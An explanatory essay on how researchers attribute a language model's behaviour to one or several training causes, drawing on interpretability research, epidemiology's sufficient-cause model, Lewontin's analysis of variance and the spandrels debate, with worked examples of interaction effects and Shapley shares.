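# Attributing a model's behaviour to one training cause or to several interacting causes

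## Explaining a behaviour by how the model was trained

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's language models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the habit grew over several generations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave unusually high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

A training cause of a behaviour is anything in how developers trained the model that, if changed, would have changed the behaviour. It can be the data, the objective, the architecture, the order of events, or chance. A behaviour can have one such cause or several, and several causes can add up, substitute for each other, or work only in combination. Whether finding one cause is enough to explain the behaviour depends partly on how training works and partly on what sort of evidence the researcher has.

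### How training produces a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons, and the connections between them. The strengths of these connections, called weights, together determine how the model responds to any input. Nobody writes the weights by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people design the training procedure without specifying what the model will learn from it.

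Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, which is the loss. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would cost too much, so developers estimate it from a small random batch of examples, a method known as stochastic gradient descent. One step looks like this:

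w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t); B(t))

Here w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, B(t) is the batch, L is the loss on that batch, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. The formula includes several kinds of cause. The data enter through B and the objective through L. The architecture determines how L depends on w, and chance enters through the starting weights w(0) and the order of the batches. Selection (the systematic pressure to lower the loss), constraint and drift therefore all act in the same update. Each step also starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early event can alter the effect of everything that comes later.

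The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train large models in stages. In pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which post-training then refines. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and adjusts its weights to make outputs with a high score, or reward, more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer. Training a large model is so expensive that few people can do it a second time just to see what a change would have done, and this is why much of the difficulty in attributing behaviour to training causes arises.

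A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure. A seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs with the same procedure but different seeds produce different weights and sometimes different behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save partway through a run.

Researchers can also study the components of the finished model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, defines a circuit as the part of the network that is causally responsible for a specific behaviour. One way to find a circuit is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one input, replace a component's activation (the value it passes on) with its value on a contrasting input, and measure how much the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero,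 its average value, or a value from another input. Replacing it with zero can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, which can make the results noisy (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). A circuit counts as faithful if the behaviour persists when researchers ablate everything outside it. "Ablation" can also mean leaving one ingredient out of training and training the model again.

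### Three questions about one behaviour

Suppose a model switches to French without being asked. One can ask how the finished model does this, why training produced a model that does it, and how much each training cause contributed. People often conflate these questions, although answering one may not help much with the others.

The "how" question concerns the mechanism, meaning the parts inside the finished model that interact to produce the behaviour. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, gave an example in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Researchers might find a neuron that activates when the model is about to produce French, and might even show that increasing its activation produces more French. That would be a causal result about the mechanism, but it would leave open why the model has such a neuron, and therefore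 what to expect of the next model trained the same way.

An origin explanation addresses why training produced the mechanism or the behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require. They separate asking why a model did X on input Y from asking why the model developed the behaviour at all. They grant that the first question is useful, for instance to companies that have to vouch for a product, but they consider it limited as science and the second more scientific. An answer to the first may hold for only one set of weights, whereas an account of the training process can apply to every model the process produces.

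Even a correct explanation of a behaviour's origin can leave open how much each cause contributed. French text in pre-training and French examples in fine-tuning may both have mattered, one far more than the other. Measuring their contributions requires deciding what to hold fixed. The seed-averaged effect of removing the fine-tuning examples is the average change over many reruns with different seeds. The run-specific effect is the change the removal would have made to this particular model, with all its random choices left as they were. These effects can differ. This matters for data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Examples that come late in training influence the model more, so reshuffling the data and retraining does not measure how much each example contributed in one particular run. Biderman and colleagues complain that work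 in the area commonly confuses the two effects.

Knowing what a neuron responds to in a finished model can suggest the wrong explanation for why training produced it. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly only to a single class of picture, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improved when researchers kept these neurons from developing during training, so the obvious explanation, that they develop because good classification needs them, is wrong. Later work that Biderman and colleagues cite explains them as a vestige of early training.

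### The case against looking only at the end

Saphra made the general argument in a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. She uses the title phrase to describe explaining a model from its final state while ignoring how it developed, as people explained the traits of animals before Darwin. She worries about just-so stories, which are appealing explanations that fit the finished model but have never been tested against its training history.

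She gives several reasons why a structure in a finished model might not be a working part. It might be vestigial, having helped earlier in training and then lost its use. It might be a by-product of something else the model learned, never useful in itself. Or it might have mattered only because some later structure could not have formed without it. Intervening on the finished model is of limited help, because switching off a component puts the rest of the network in conditions that did not occur in training. Performance may collapse for that reason, whether or not the component was central to the model's strategy.

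In an example from her own research, her team fine-tuned text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The finished models were compatible with two explanations. The runs might have become trapped in separate basins of the loss surface (regions from which small downhill steps do not lead out), or one cluster might have held slower runs that would have joined the other given more time. To tell these apart, the team looked at checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on. Trapping therefore explains part of the variation, but perhaps not all of it, because some models did cross over to the better cluster.

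Saphra proposed that anyone who analyses a trained model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints, which are available for a few public model families, such as Pythia and MultiBERTs. She conceded that the finished model is enough to support simple claims, such as that certain neurons activate in the presence of certain properties. She also conceded that observing training is not enough to establish causes, and wrote that researchers have to intervene to establish them.

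### A grid for the evidence

In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra developed the complaint into a classification. The prinia is an African bird, and each female lays eggs with her own distinctive markings. European naturalists thought the markings were camouflage, based only on looking at the eggs. Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that the markings help the bird tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Very different types of evidence later supported him. Species that such parasites favour have more individual markings than other nesting birds, and when a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its markings fade over the generations.

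Saphra distinguishes three types of evidence. Observational evidence shows that a trait is present alongside the behaviour of interest. Correlational evidence shows whether the trait and the behaviour occur together across many models that vary naturally. Causal evidence shows whether the behaviour changes when the researcher changes the trait. Researchers can gather each type from finished models or during training, which gives six combinations.

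Most of the examples in Saphra's essay concern BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. BERT's attention heads control how much it draws on each other word when it processes a given one, and some of them specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, asked whether these specialised heads matter for the model's command of grammar. Saphra's essay has no example of correlation over the course of training, but Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide one in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They trained 40 small models, identical except for the random seed, to do addition modulo 113.

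| | From finished models | Over the course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | BERT has grammatical heads, and it also handles grammar well. | The heads form abruptly about 20,000 steps in, and scores on a grammar test jump soon after. |
| Correlational | Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, the strength of the heads shows no significant correlation with grammar scores. | Among runs learning modular addition, those that take a more direct path through training learn the general rule sooner. |
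| Causal | Removing grammatical heads damages performance more than removing other heads. | Penalising the heads during training prevents the jump in grammar scores. |

The left-hand column does not settle the case of the grammatical heads. They might be a by-product, which would explain why they exist and why their strength is unrelated to grammar scores. They could be a by-product even though removing them damages the model, because a vestigial structure can become deeply entangled with the rest of the network. But the missing correlation is not decisive, as Saphra points out, because the heads may vary too little across seeds to make a visible difference.

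The explanations in the right-hand column are better, though some more than others. The heads appear before the grammatical ability, as we would expect if the ability depended on them, but this order doesn't prove that they cause it. The arithmetic result is a correlation. Hu and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights fell by a moderate amount in fast runs just after they memorised the training examples, and by less or more in slower runs. The fall might speed up learning, or something else in the starting weights might cause both.

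Only the intervention during training directly tests whether the ability needs the heads to develop. After 100,000 steps, Chen and colleagues measured a grammar score of 0.67 for models with the heads suppressed and 0.74 for ordinary ones, averaged over three seeds each. Encouraging the heads throughout training left the score at 0.74 and made the model worse at its main task of predicting words. So the heads contribute to grammar, but a model without them still gets a fair amount of grammar right in some other way.

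Saphra built the grid to test whether an internal structure matters for an ability. It also works for training causes if a dataset or a reward replaces the structure. Filling the bottom right cell then requires retraining the model with that ingredient changed. For large commercial models, this is the evidence outsiders are least likely to have. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, Saphra told Quanta Magazine, and access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still.

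### From a complaint to a research programme

By 2026 the study of training was a recognised part of interpretability research. The survey by Barez and colleagues, whose many authors include Saphra and Stella Biderman, lists "developmental interpretability", the study of how models learn, among six current research orientations. In June 2026 the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, extended the argument from interpretability to AI research as a whole.

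The paper criticises "fixing it in post", a film-makers' phrase for leaving problems on the set to be repaired in editing. It recounts that when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI quietly appended words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's underlying bias unchanged. The paper argues that developers should ask why the model acquired the bias and how training could have avoided it.

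The paper proposes measuring progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when a run is heading toward a bad result, and eventually design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already predict the loss from model size and computing budget, but they can hardly predict most other properties. The paper calls these abilities necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining what drives the result. Similarly, a developer who removes a reward and sees a habit disappear has learned how to control the habit but may still know little about why it arose.

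Biderman and colleagues respond to several opposing views, including the view that nobody needs a theory as long as experiments, benchmarks and repairs keep producing better systems. They accept that this engineering has succeeded, but argue that without theory developers cannot anticipate failures, and that a repair that works at one scale may not work at the next. A related view is that AI systems should do the research themselves, whether or not humans can follow the resulting insights. They reply that faster improvement is not the same as understanding.

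Others hold that neural networks are too complex, or their training too random, for a theory to explain. One reply is that researchers have already found regularities, and that thermodynamics and genetics use statistical tools to handle very noisy processes. This answers the objection well for averages, but less well for someone who wants to know why one particular model picked up a particular habit, since a statistical law can hold across a thousand runs without determining what happens in any one of them.

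The last objection comes from safety researchers who want to reduce harms first, because models will be deployed before there is a theory. Biderman and colleagues grant that stopgaps are often necessary, but add that many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), are "a direct result" of fixing problems after training. This is a strong claim because it attributes those failures to a single cause. Jailbreaks may also result partly from the architecture or from the variety of what users can type. To separate these possibilities, one would have to compare models whose developers dealt with the same harms at different stages of training.

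## Whether confirming one cause rules out others

Jailbreaks may result partly from fixing problems late and partly from the architecture. Evidence for one cause counts against the other only if there is some reason both cannot be true, and often there is none. Two explanations of the same behaviour can be related in four ways. They may answer different questions about it. They may describe causes that act in parallel, whether each adds its own effect or neither does much without the other. They may describe causes where one works through the other. Or they may be rivals, meaning that they cannot both be right. Confirming one explanation refutes the other only in this last case.

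### Explanations that answer different questions

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes that he considered equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species, unlike that of the screech owl nesting next to it, has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to seasonal signals. The days had shortened enough to make it ready to leave. On that day, a mass of cold air arrived from the north. Mayr called the short days and the cold air, together with the state of the bird's body, proximate causes. He called the lack of winter food and the genetic constitution ultimate causes, which natural selection had built into the species over thousands of generations.

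Mayr thought that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. His example was the growth of a tadpole's legs. Earlier writers had explained it as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb countered with the discovery that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes its legs grow. That discovery explains what triggers the growth, but not why tadpoles evolved to respond to the thyroid in this way. Later critics have objected to how strictly Mayr separated the two kinds of cause, but *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, which summarises their case, accepts that proximate and ultimate causes are not alternatives.

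Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual develops it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) applied these questions to machines in *Machine behaviour*. Training belongs under development. Function concerns why people keep and copy a system with a given behaviour, and evolution concerns what the system has inherited from earlier designs. Suppose a social media site's ranking algorithm shows people mostly views they already hold. Its developers trained it to maximise engagement, which explains how it came to behave this way. Sites that do not maximise engagement may also lose out to sites that do, which would explain why such algorithms are common. Confirming the role of the training objective gives no evidence against this commercial explanation.

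### Causes in parallel, causes in series, and rivals

Explanations can also answer the same question without competing. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The ice and the poor balance both contribute to the fall, neither through the other, and learning about the ice is no reason to doubt that the balance mattered. The head injury contributes by causing the poor balance. An investigator who compared only people with equally poor balance might find that a past head injury made no difference to their risk of breaking a hip, and wrongly conclude that the injury was irrelevant.

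In studying training, people can easily mistake one confirmed cause for the only cause. Suppose a reward leads one model to use a phrase often, and its developers then fine-tune the next model on that model's replies. Both the fine-tuning data and the reward are causes of the next model's habit, because the reward acts through the data. Changing the reward but keeping the old fine-tuning data will have no effect on the next model.

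In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) describes a chain that runs from a person's metabolism through skin colour and discrimination in hiring to a lower income. The usual statistical analysis would show this only as a heritable component of "economic success". That result would not be evidence against discrimination, because discrimination is one of the links in the chain.

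Two explanations are true rivals only if they make incompatible claims. Rothman and Greenland recount two explanations for why women who took replacement oestrogen had a considerably higher risk of endometrial cancer than other women. One was that oestrogen causes the cancer. Horwitz and Feinstein proposed instead that oestrogen causes symptoms such as bleeding, which send women to a doctor, who then finds cancers earlier. If so, the excess should have been greatest in women who had taken oestrogen only briefly, because the bleeding tends to begin soon after they start. But the association was the same in long-term and short-term users, which refuted the proposal for all but a small fraction of the cancers. Earlier detection could still account for that small fraction, so the two explanations are rivals only if each claims to account for the whole excess.

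Lewontin distinguished two tasks that people tend to confuse. The first is choosing between alternative causes, such as whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many genes of small effect combined with the environment. These are, at least in principle, alternatives that evidence can decide between. The second is analysing causes that interact to produce a single result. Lewontin blamed the quarrel over nature and nurture on this confusion, since people asked whether a trait came from genes or from the environment when every trait comes from both. Asking whether a model's habit came from the data or from the reward can be the same mistake.

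### What the later evidence does to camouflage

European naturalists explained the markings on the prinia's egg as camouflage, while Swynnerton explained them as a signature that exposes a parasite's egg. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* presents these explanations roughly as rivals and calls the evidence for Swynnerton's indisputable. That evidence comes from favoured hosts, from islands, and from a comparison of continents, which shows that nesting birds have more elaborate egg patterns in Africa and Australia, where brood parasitism has a longer history, than in Europe. All of it concerns parasitism, and none of it tests camouflage directly, for instance by comparing how often predators find marked and plain eggs in similar nests.

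Whether the two ideas conflict depends on what they are supposed to explain. Camouflage is a plausible explanation for why the eggs have markings at all, but a poor one for why each female's markings differ from her neighbour's. If hiding were all that mattered, birds that nest in similar surroundings would tend to have similar eggs. Swynnerton's idea accounts for the differences between females.

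The later research is also mostly about individuality. In *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021) separate two features of a good signature, which are that eggs should differ between females and look alike within one female's clutch. In their review of earlier work, comparisons across species give mixed support for a link between parasitism and either feature. They find the evidence from two studies of introduced populations more compelling. Over 100 to 200 years without parasites, the eggs of different females became more alike and the eggs within a clutch became less alike. This is good evidence that parasites maintain signatures, but it is hardly evidence against camouflage, because a population's eggs can become more alike while all of them remain well hidden. A complete loss of markings would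 be stronger evidence against camouflage, though fewer predators in the new home could also explain it.

*Interclutch variability in egg characteristics in two species of rail* lists other proposed functions of pigment: regulating the embryo's temperature, strengthening the shell and protecting against microbes. It adds that signatures can develop without parasites in colonial seabirds and other birds that nest close together and risk mistaking a neighbour's nest for their own.

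Caves and colleagues suggest one reason why comparisons across species give mixed results. If a host species' eggs vary a lot between females, a parasite's egg will rarely match the clutch it is laid in, so the host gains little from making each clutch more uniform. Hosts with very uniform clutches can detect even a close match, which reduces the benefit of variation between females. Either defence can therefore weaken selection for the other. The team measured eggs from 25 Zambian species and found that, among parasitised species, clutches were less uniform where females combined colours and patterns less predictably. If parasites can produce either defence, a researcher who looks for only one may find a weak association with parasitism even though parasites are responsible for both.

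A trait can also outlast its cause. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, studied a songbird in a place where it breeds without the cuckoos that parasitise it in its native range. The variation in its egg colour had changed, but its rejection of foreign eggs had not. Someone who knew only that the birds reject foreign eggs where there are no cuckoos might conclude that cuckoos had not caused the behaviour.

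The evidence for signatures refutes the claim that the prinia's egg markings are only camouflage, and leaves little of their individuality for camouflage to explain. It is still unknown whether the speckles also help to hide the egg.

### Explaining away

Probability theory gives a more exact account of what confirming one cause does to another. Suppose a behaviour has two possible causes, A and B. Each is present in one model in five, independently of the other. Each is enough by itself to produce the behaviour, and nothing else produces it. A model then lacks the behaviour only if it lacks both causes, so

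P(behaviour) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

P(B, given the behaviour) = 0.2 / 0.36 ≈ 0.56

Seeing the behaviour raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.56. If a researcher then confirms that A was present, the probability of B returns to 0.2. A would have produced the behaviour with or without B, so the behaviour is no longer evidence about B. This is usually called explaining away. Confirming A removes the extra reason to suspect B, but it does not rule B out, because B still has a probability of 0.2.

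If the behaviour instead requires both causes, B is certain as soon as the behaviour appears, and confirming A does not change that. If A and B are alternative causes that never occur together, each has a probability of 0.5 once the behaviour appears, and confirming A reduces B's probability to 0. Confirming A can therefore leave B's probability at 1, 0.2 or 0, and the researcher cannot tell which is right from that confirmation alone.

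The calculation also assumes that the causes are independent to begin with, but they may not be in training. A company that wants a playful model may well add playful examples to the data and reward playful replies, so finding one of these causes is a reason to expect the other.

A more basic limit is that explaining away concerns whether a cause was present, and developers usually know what went into a model. If they already know that both the data and the reward were there, they want to know how much each contributed to the behaviour.

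### Two causes that are both present

Take again the model that switches to French without being asked, and let A be French text in pre-training and B French examples in fine-tuning. Suppose that researchers train models with and without each ingredient, and that the share of English prompts answered in French is 5% with neither, 10% with A alone, 12% with B alone and 40% with both. (The numbers are invented.) A alone adds 5 points and B alone adds 7, so if the effects simply added up, both together would give 17%. The difference between that and the actual 40% is the interaction:

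40 − 10 − 12 + 5 = 23 points

In the model with both ingredients, removing A lowers the rate from 40% to 12%, a loss of 28 points. Removing B lowers it to 10%, a loss of 30. These losses add up to 58 points, although the two ingredients together raised the rate by only 35. The 23 points of interaction disappear whichever ingredient is removed, so adding the losses counts them twice.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team, gives shares that add up to the whole gain. It is calculated by adding the ingredients one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each ingredient's contribution. A contributes 5 points when it comes first and 28 when it comes second, an average of 16.5. B contributes 7 or 30, an average of 18.5, which brings the total to 35.

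This works only because the rule adopts the convention that every order counts equally. With two causes, that splits the interaction evenly, 11.5 points each. The measurements don't require an even split. One could just as well argue that pre-training comes first in reality, and give A 5 points and B 30. The shares also depend on what counts as one ingredient. Suppose the fine-tuning examples come in two files, and neither file has any effect without the other. Treating the files as separate ingredients lowers A's share from 16.5 to about 12.7, although the models and their behaviour are unchanged. The share also doesn't predict the result of any intervention. A developer who removes A will see a fall of 28 points, not 16.5.

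Other sets of rates lead to different conclusions. The last column below applies the earlier calculation to each set. It gives the probability that B was present, before and after learning that A was, given a single French reply from a model of unknown training. Each ingredient is assumed to be present in one model in five.

| Neither / A / B / both (%) | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B | Interaction | Probability of B, before and after confirming A |
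|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 10 / 12 / 17 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.35, then 0.30 |
| 5 / 10 / 12 / 40 | 28 | 30 | 23 | 0.42, then 0.50 |
| 5 / 40 / 40 / 40 | 0 | 0 | −35 | 0.45, then 0.20 |
| 5 / 10 / 12 / 24 | 12 | 14 | 7 | 0.38, then 0.38 |

With rates of 5, 10, 12 and 40, confirming A makes B more likely. A French reply is rare with A alone and common with both, so a French reply from a model known to have A suggests that B is also present. It would therefore be a mistake to rule out B because A was confirmed.

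If the rates are 5%, 40%, 40% and 40%, the behaviour is overdetermined. Either ingredient alone is enough to bring the rate to 40%, so removing only one changes nothing. A researcher who removed one, restored it, and then removed the other would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would lower the rate by 35 points. Grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training examples, may also have several sufficient causes. Inside trained models, a backup component can similarly hide the effect of removing another.

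A cause can change when an outcome occurs without changing whether it eventually occurs. *How many are affected?*, a commentary on an epidemiological paper by Gatto and Campbell, discusses their hypothetical woman who has a gene deletion and develops liver cancer after four years. Without the deletion, she would have developed it after eight. The deletion therefore makes no difference to whether she gets cancer during a twelve-year study, but it does during a six-year one. A training ingredient could likewise make a behaviour appear earlier without changing the finished model, and only a comparison at an earlier checkpoint would reveal its effect.

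With rates of 5%, 10%, 12% and 24%, A and B interact on an additive scale but not on a multiplicative one. The rate with both causes is 7 points higher than the separate effects would add up to, but A doubles the rate whether or not B is present, from 5% to 10% and from 12% to 24%. Rothman and Greenland give a similar example with hypothetical cancer rates per 100,000 person-years: 1 case in people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 in drinkers, 4 in smokers and 12 in people who do both. Smoking quadruples the rate in drinkers and non-drinkers alike, yet the 12 cases are 6 more than the sum of the baseline and the separate effects. A claim that two causes interact, or do not, is therefore incomplete without its scale. The additive scale is the relevant one for estimating how many unwanted replies a change would prevent. The multiplicative scale matters for explaining away, which is why the probability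 of B in the last row does not change.

### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Lewontin argued that if causes interact, we cannot say how much of an individual result each one produced. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and bricks. He thought it just as absurd to split a man's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

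Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by asking about differences between individuals instead. In the analysis of variance, the statistical method Lewontin was criticising, one writes

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here Y is one individual's height, for example, and m is the population average. G is the average height of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average height of everyone in the same environment. GE is the part of the deviation that depends on the particular combination of genes and environment, and e is the remaining individual error. Lewontin objected that G and E are averages over a particular population, so the result depends on which genes and environments are common there at the time and may not hold anywhere else.

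In the French example, A raises the rate by 5 points in models without the fine-tuning examples (B) and by 28 points in models with them. If a tenth of a developer's models have B, the average effect of A is 7.3 points. If nine tenths have B, it is 25.7 points. A appears more than three times as important in the second case, although its effect on any given model is the same. Lewontin also pointed out that eliminating one source of variation can increase the total. If half the models have A and half have B, independently, the variance of their French rates is about 187. If every model has B, only A still varies, but the variance rises to 196.

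Rothman and Greenland make a similar point with a trait of chickens called yellow shanks, which requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one of them and conclude that it is genetic. Another farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some of the birds white corn, will conclude that the trait comes from diet. A company that uses the same pre-training data for all its models and varies only the fine-tuning is like the second farmer. Fine-tuning will seem to explain every difference between its models, however much their behaviour also depends on the shared data.

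Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction instead, meaning the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four French rates are a small norm of reaction. Researchers can't obtain one for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. Developers can train the same architecture from the same starting weights on different data, so the main obstacle for models is cost.

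Lewontin allowed an exception when effects simply add up, as in the rates 5, 10, 12 and 17. A then makes the same difference with or without B, and its share no longer depends on what else is common in the population. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that credit cannot be divided between causes in a single case, but adds that one factor may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Northcott shares Lewontin's distrust of the analysis of variance as a way to measure this. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, says Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. The same problem can arise with training, where "the effect of fine-tuning" may refer to a difference between two groups of models before anyone knows which property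 of the fine-tuning data produced it.

Kenneth Rothman introduced an epidemiological model in *Causes* (1976) that explains why the percentages overlap. In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome but would not do so if any one condition were missing. Each condition is a component cause. A disease usually has several sufficient causes, and the same component may belong to more than one of them. Most causes that researchers identify are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease.

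Suppose that neither ingredient ever prevents a French reply, and that each prompt has a definite outcome under each of the four conditions. Of 100 prompts, 5 get a French reply in any case. The 23 points of interaction are then the number of prompts that require both ingredients minus the number for which either one is enough. Since A alone adds only 5 French replies, either one is enough for at most 5 prompts, so between 23 and 28 of the 40 French replies require both. The rates do not narrow this range further. As *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* observes, several mechanisms are often consistent with the same effect on an individual. An additive interaction of zero also does not prove that the causes never work together, because the two kinds of prompt might be equal in number.

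Replies that require both causes count in full toward each, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. Among the people in Rothman and Greenland's example who both smoke and drink, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cancers, or 75%, and drinking for 8 of 12, or 67%. Rothman and Greenland recall a dispute from the 1970s over an estimate that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to people's occupations. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancers, leaving far less than 40% for occupation. Rothman and Greenland call this fallacious because it assumes that every cancer has a single cause. It would be the same mistake to argue that if the data account for 80% of a model's habit, the reward can account for at most 20%.

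### The case for naming one cause

Nobody can list every condition behind a behaviour, and a full list might not be much use. Mayr conceded that it is hardly illuminating to learn that a given cause is one of a complex set of interacting causes, although he thought biologists could often say no more than that. Parsimony is a better reason to settle on a single cause, and so is the possibility that a single cause may be all anyone needs to change.

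Parsimony, here the preference for a single cause, is a sensible starting point when the causes are rare. In the example where each sufficient cause had a prior of 0.2, both are present in only 11% of the models that show the behaviour, and exactly one is present in the other 89%. With priors of 0.8, both are present in two thirds of the models that show the behaviour. If the training records show that both causes were present, the preference for one is irrelevant.

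People also assume that effects add up on grounds of parsimony, because an additive model is simpler. Lewontin rejected this as prejudice. He argued that main effects may be large early in a system's development, but that they fade and interactions predominate as the system approaches equilibrium. He admitted that it was not clear how this applied to genes and environment, and it is no clearer how it would apply to a network near the end of training. Still, additivity needs evidence, like any other claim about how causes combine.

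The practical argument is stronger. Rothman and Greenland note that blocking one component prevents every case that depends on it, even if the other components are unknown. They also explain that a light switch seems to be the cause of the light because it is usually the only part anyone has to operate. The wiring and the bulb are just as necessary, but they are already in place. A developer whose model answers in French 40% of the time can cut the rate to 12% by removing A or to 10% by removing B, and may reasonably choose whichever is easier.

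For this, the developer needs to know what happens when one cause is removed and everything else stays in place. That result holds for the model tested but may not hold for the next one. If the rate is 5 with neither A nor B, and 40 with either or both, a team that removed A from a model without B would see the rate fall by 35 points and might announce that it had found the cause. If the team later built a model that included B, leaving out A would not lower the rate.

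Sometimes one factor dominates. Suppose the rate of French replies was 5% with neither ingredient, 38% with A, 6% with B and 40% with both. Removing A would lower the rate by 34 points and removing B by only 2, and the Shapley shares would be 33.5 and 1.5. It would be reasonable to call A the cause of the French replies, but the researchers would know this only because they had also measured the rate without B.

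## How selection, constraint and drift combine in gradient descent

A developer can leave out a dataset or a reward and see what changes, but selection, constraint and drift are harder to separate because they act together throughout training. Evolutionary biologists have argued for decades about a similar problem in organisms, and part of their argument also applies to training.

### By-products and untested stories

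Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one as designed by natural selection for its use. The title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on four rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves four tapering triangular spaces below it, called spandrels. Artists filled the spandrels at St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for them.

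A spandrel is a by-product that can later acquire a use, but that use doesn't explain why it exists. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but its ancestors had longer ones, and Gould and Lewontin thought the legs had probably shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

Neural networks produce by-products easily, because different behaviours share the same weights. Let q be some feature of the model's behaviour that the loss ignores, such as the probability of a French reply to an English prompt. One training step changes it by approximately

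Δq ≈ −η · (∇L · ∇q)

where η is the learning rate (the step size), ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and ∇q lists how q would change with each weight. Unless the product of the two lists happens to be zero, q changes, although training neither favours nor penalises it. Fine-tuning a model to answer French questions in French could make it answer some English questions in French in this way.

Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists accepted explanations just because they were plausible. David Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the dummy and their own mates much less after the eggs were laid. Barash inferred that males guard against infidelity mainly while another male could still father the chicks. But the males might have recognised the dummy from the first time. Barash could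 have tested this by showing the dummy to other males for the first time after the eggs had appeared, but he did not.

### Constraint as rival or as background

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes three kinds of adaptationism. Empirical adaptationists believe that selection is enough to explain most traits. Explanatory adaptationists believe that apparent design is the most important thing for evolutionary theory to explain. Methodological adaptationists recommend looking for adaptations first, as the most efficient way to find a trait's true cause, even if that cause turns out to be something else. Mayr rejected the empirical claim but accepted the other two. Similarly, a researcher can start by asking which reward a model's habit served without assuming that it served any.

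Biologists who build optimality models, such as John Maynard Smith, reply that their models already include constraints. They look for the best trait among those the organism can develop, so constraints set the range of traits on which selection acts. They add that constraints loosen over evolutionary time, as mutation supplies new variants. That point is weaker for training, where the architecture usually stays fixed and the run ends after a limited number of steps.

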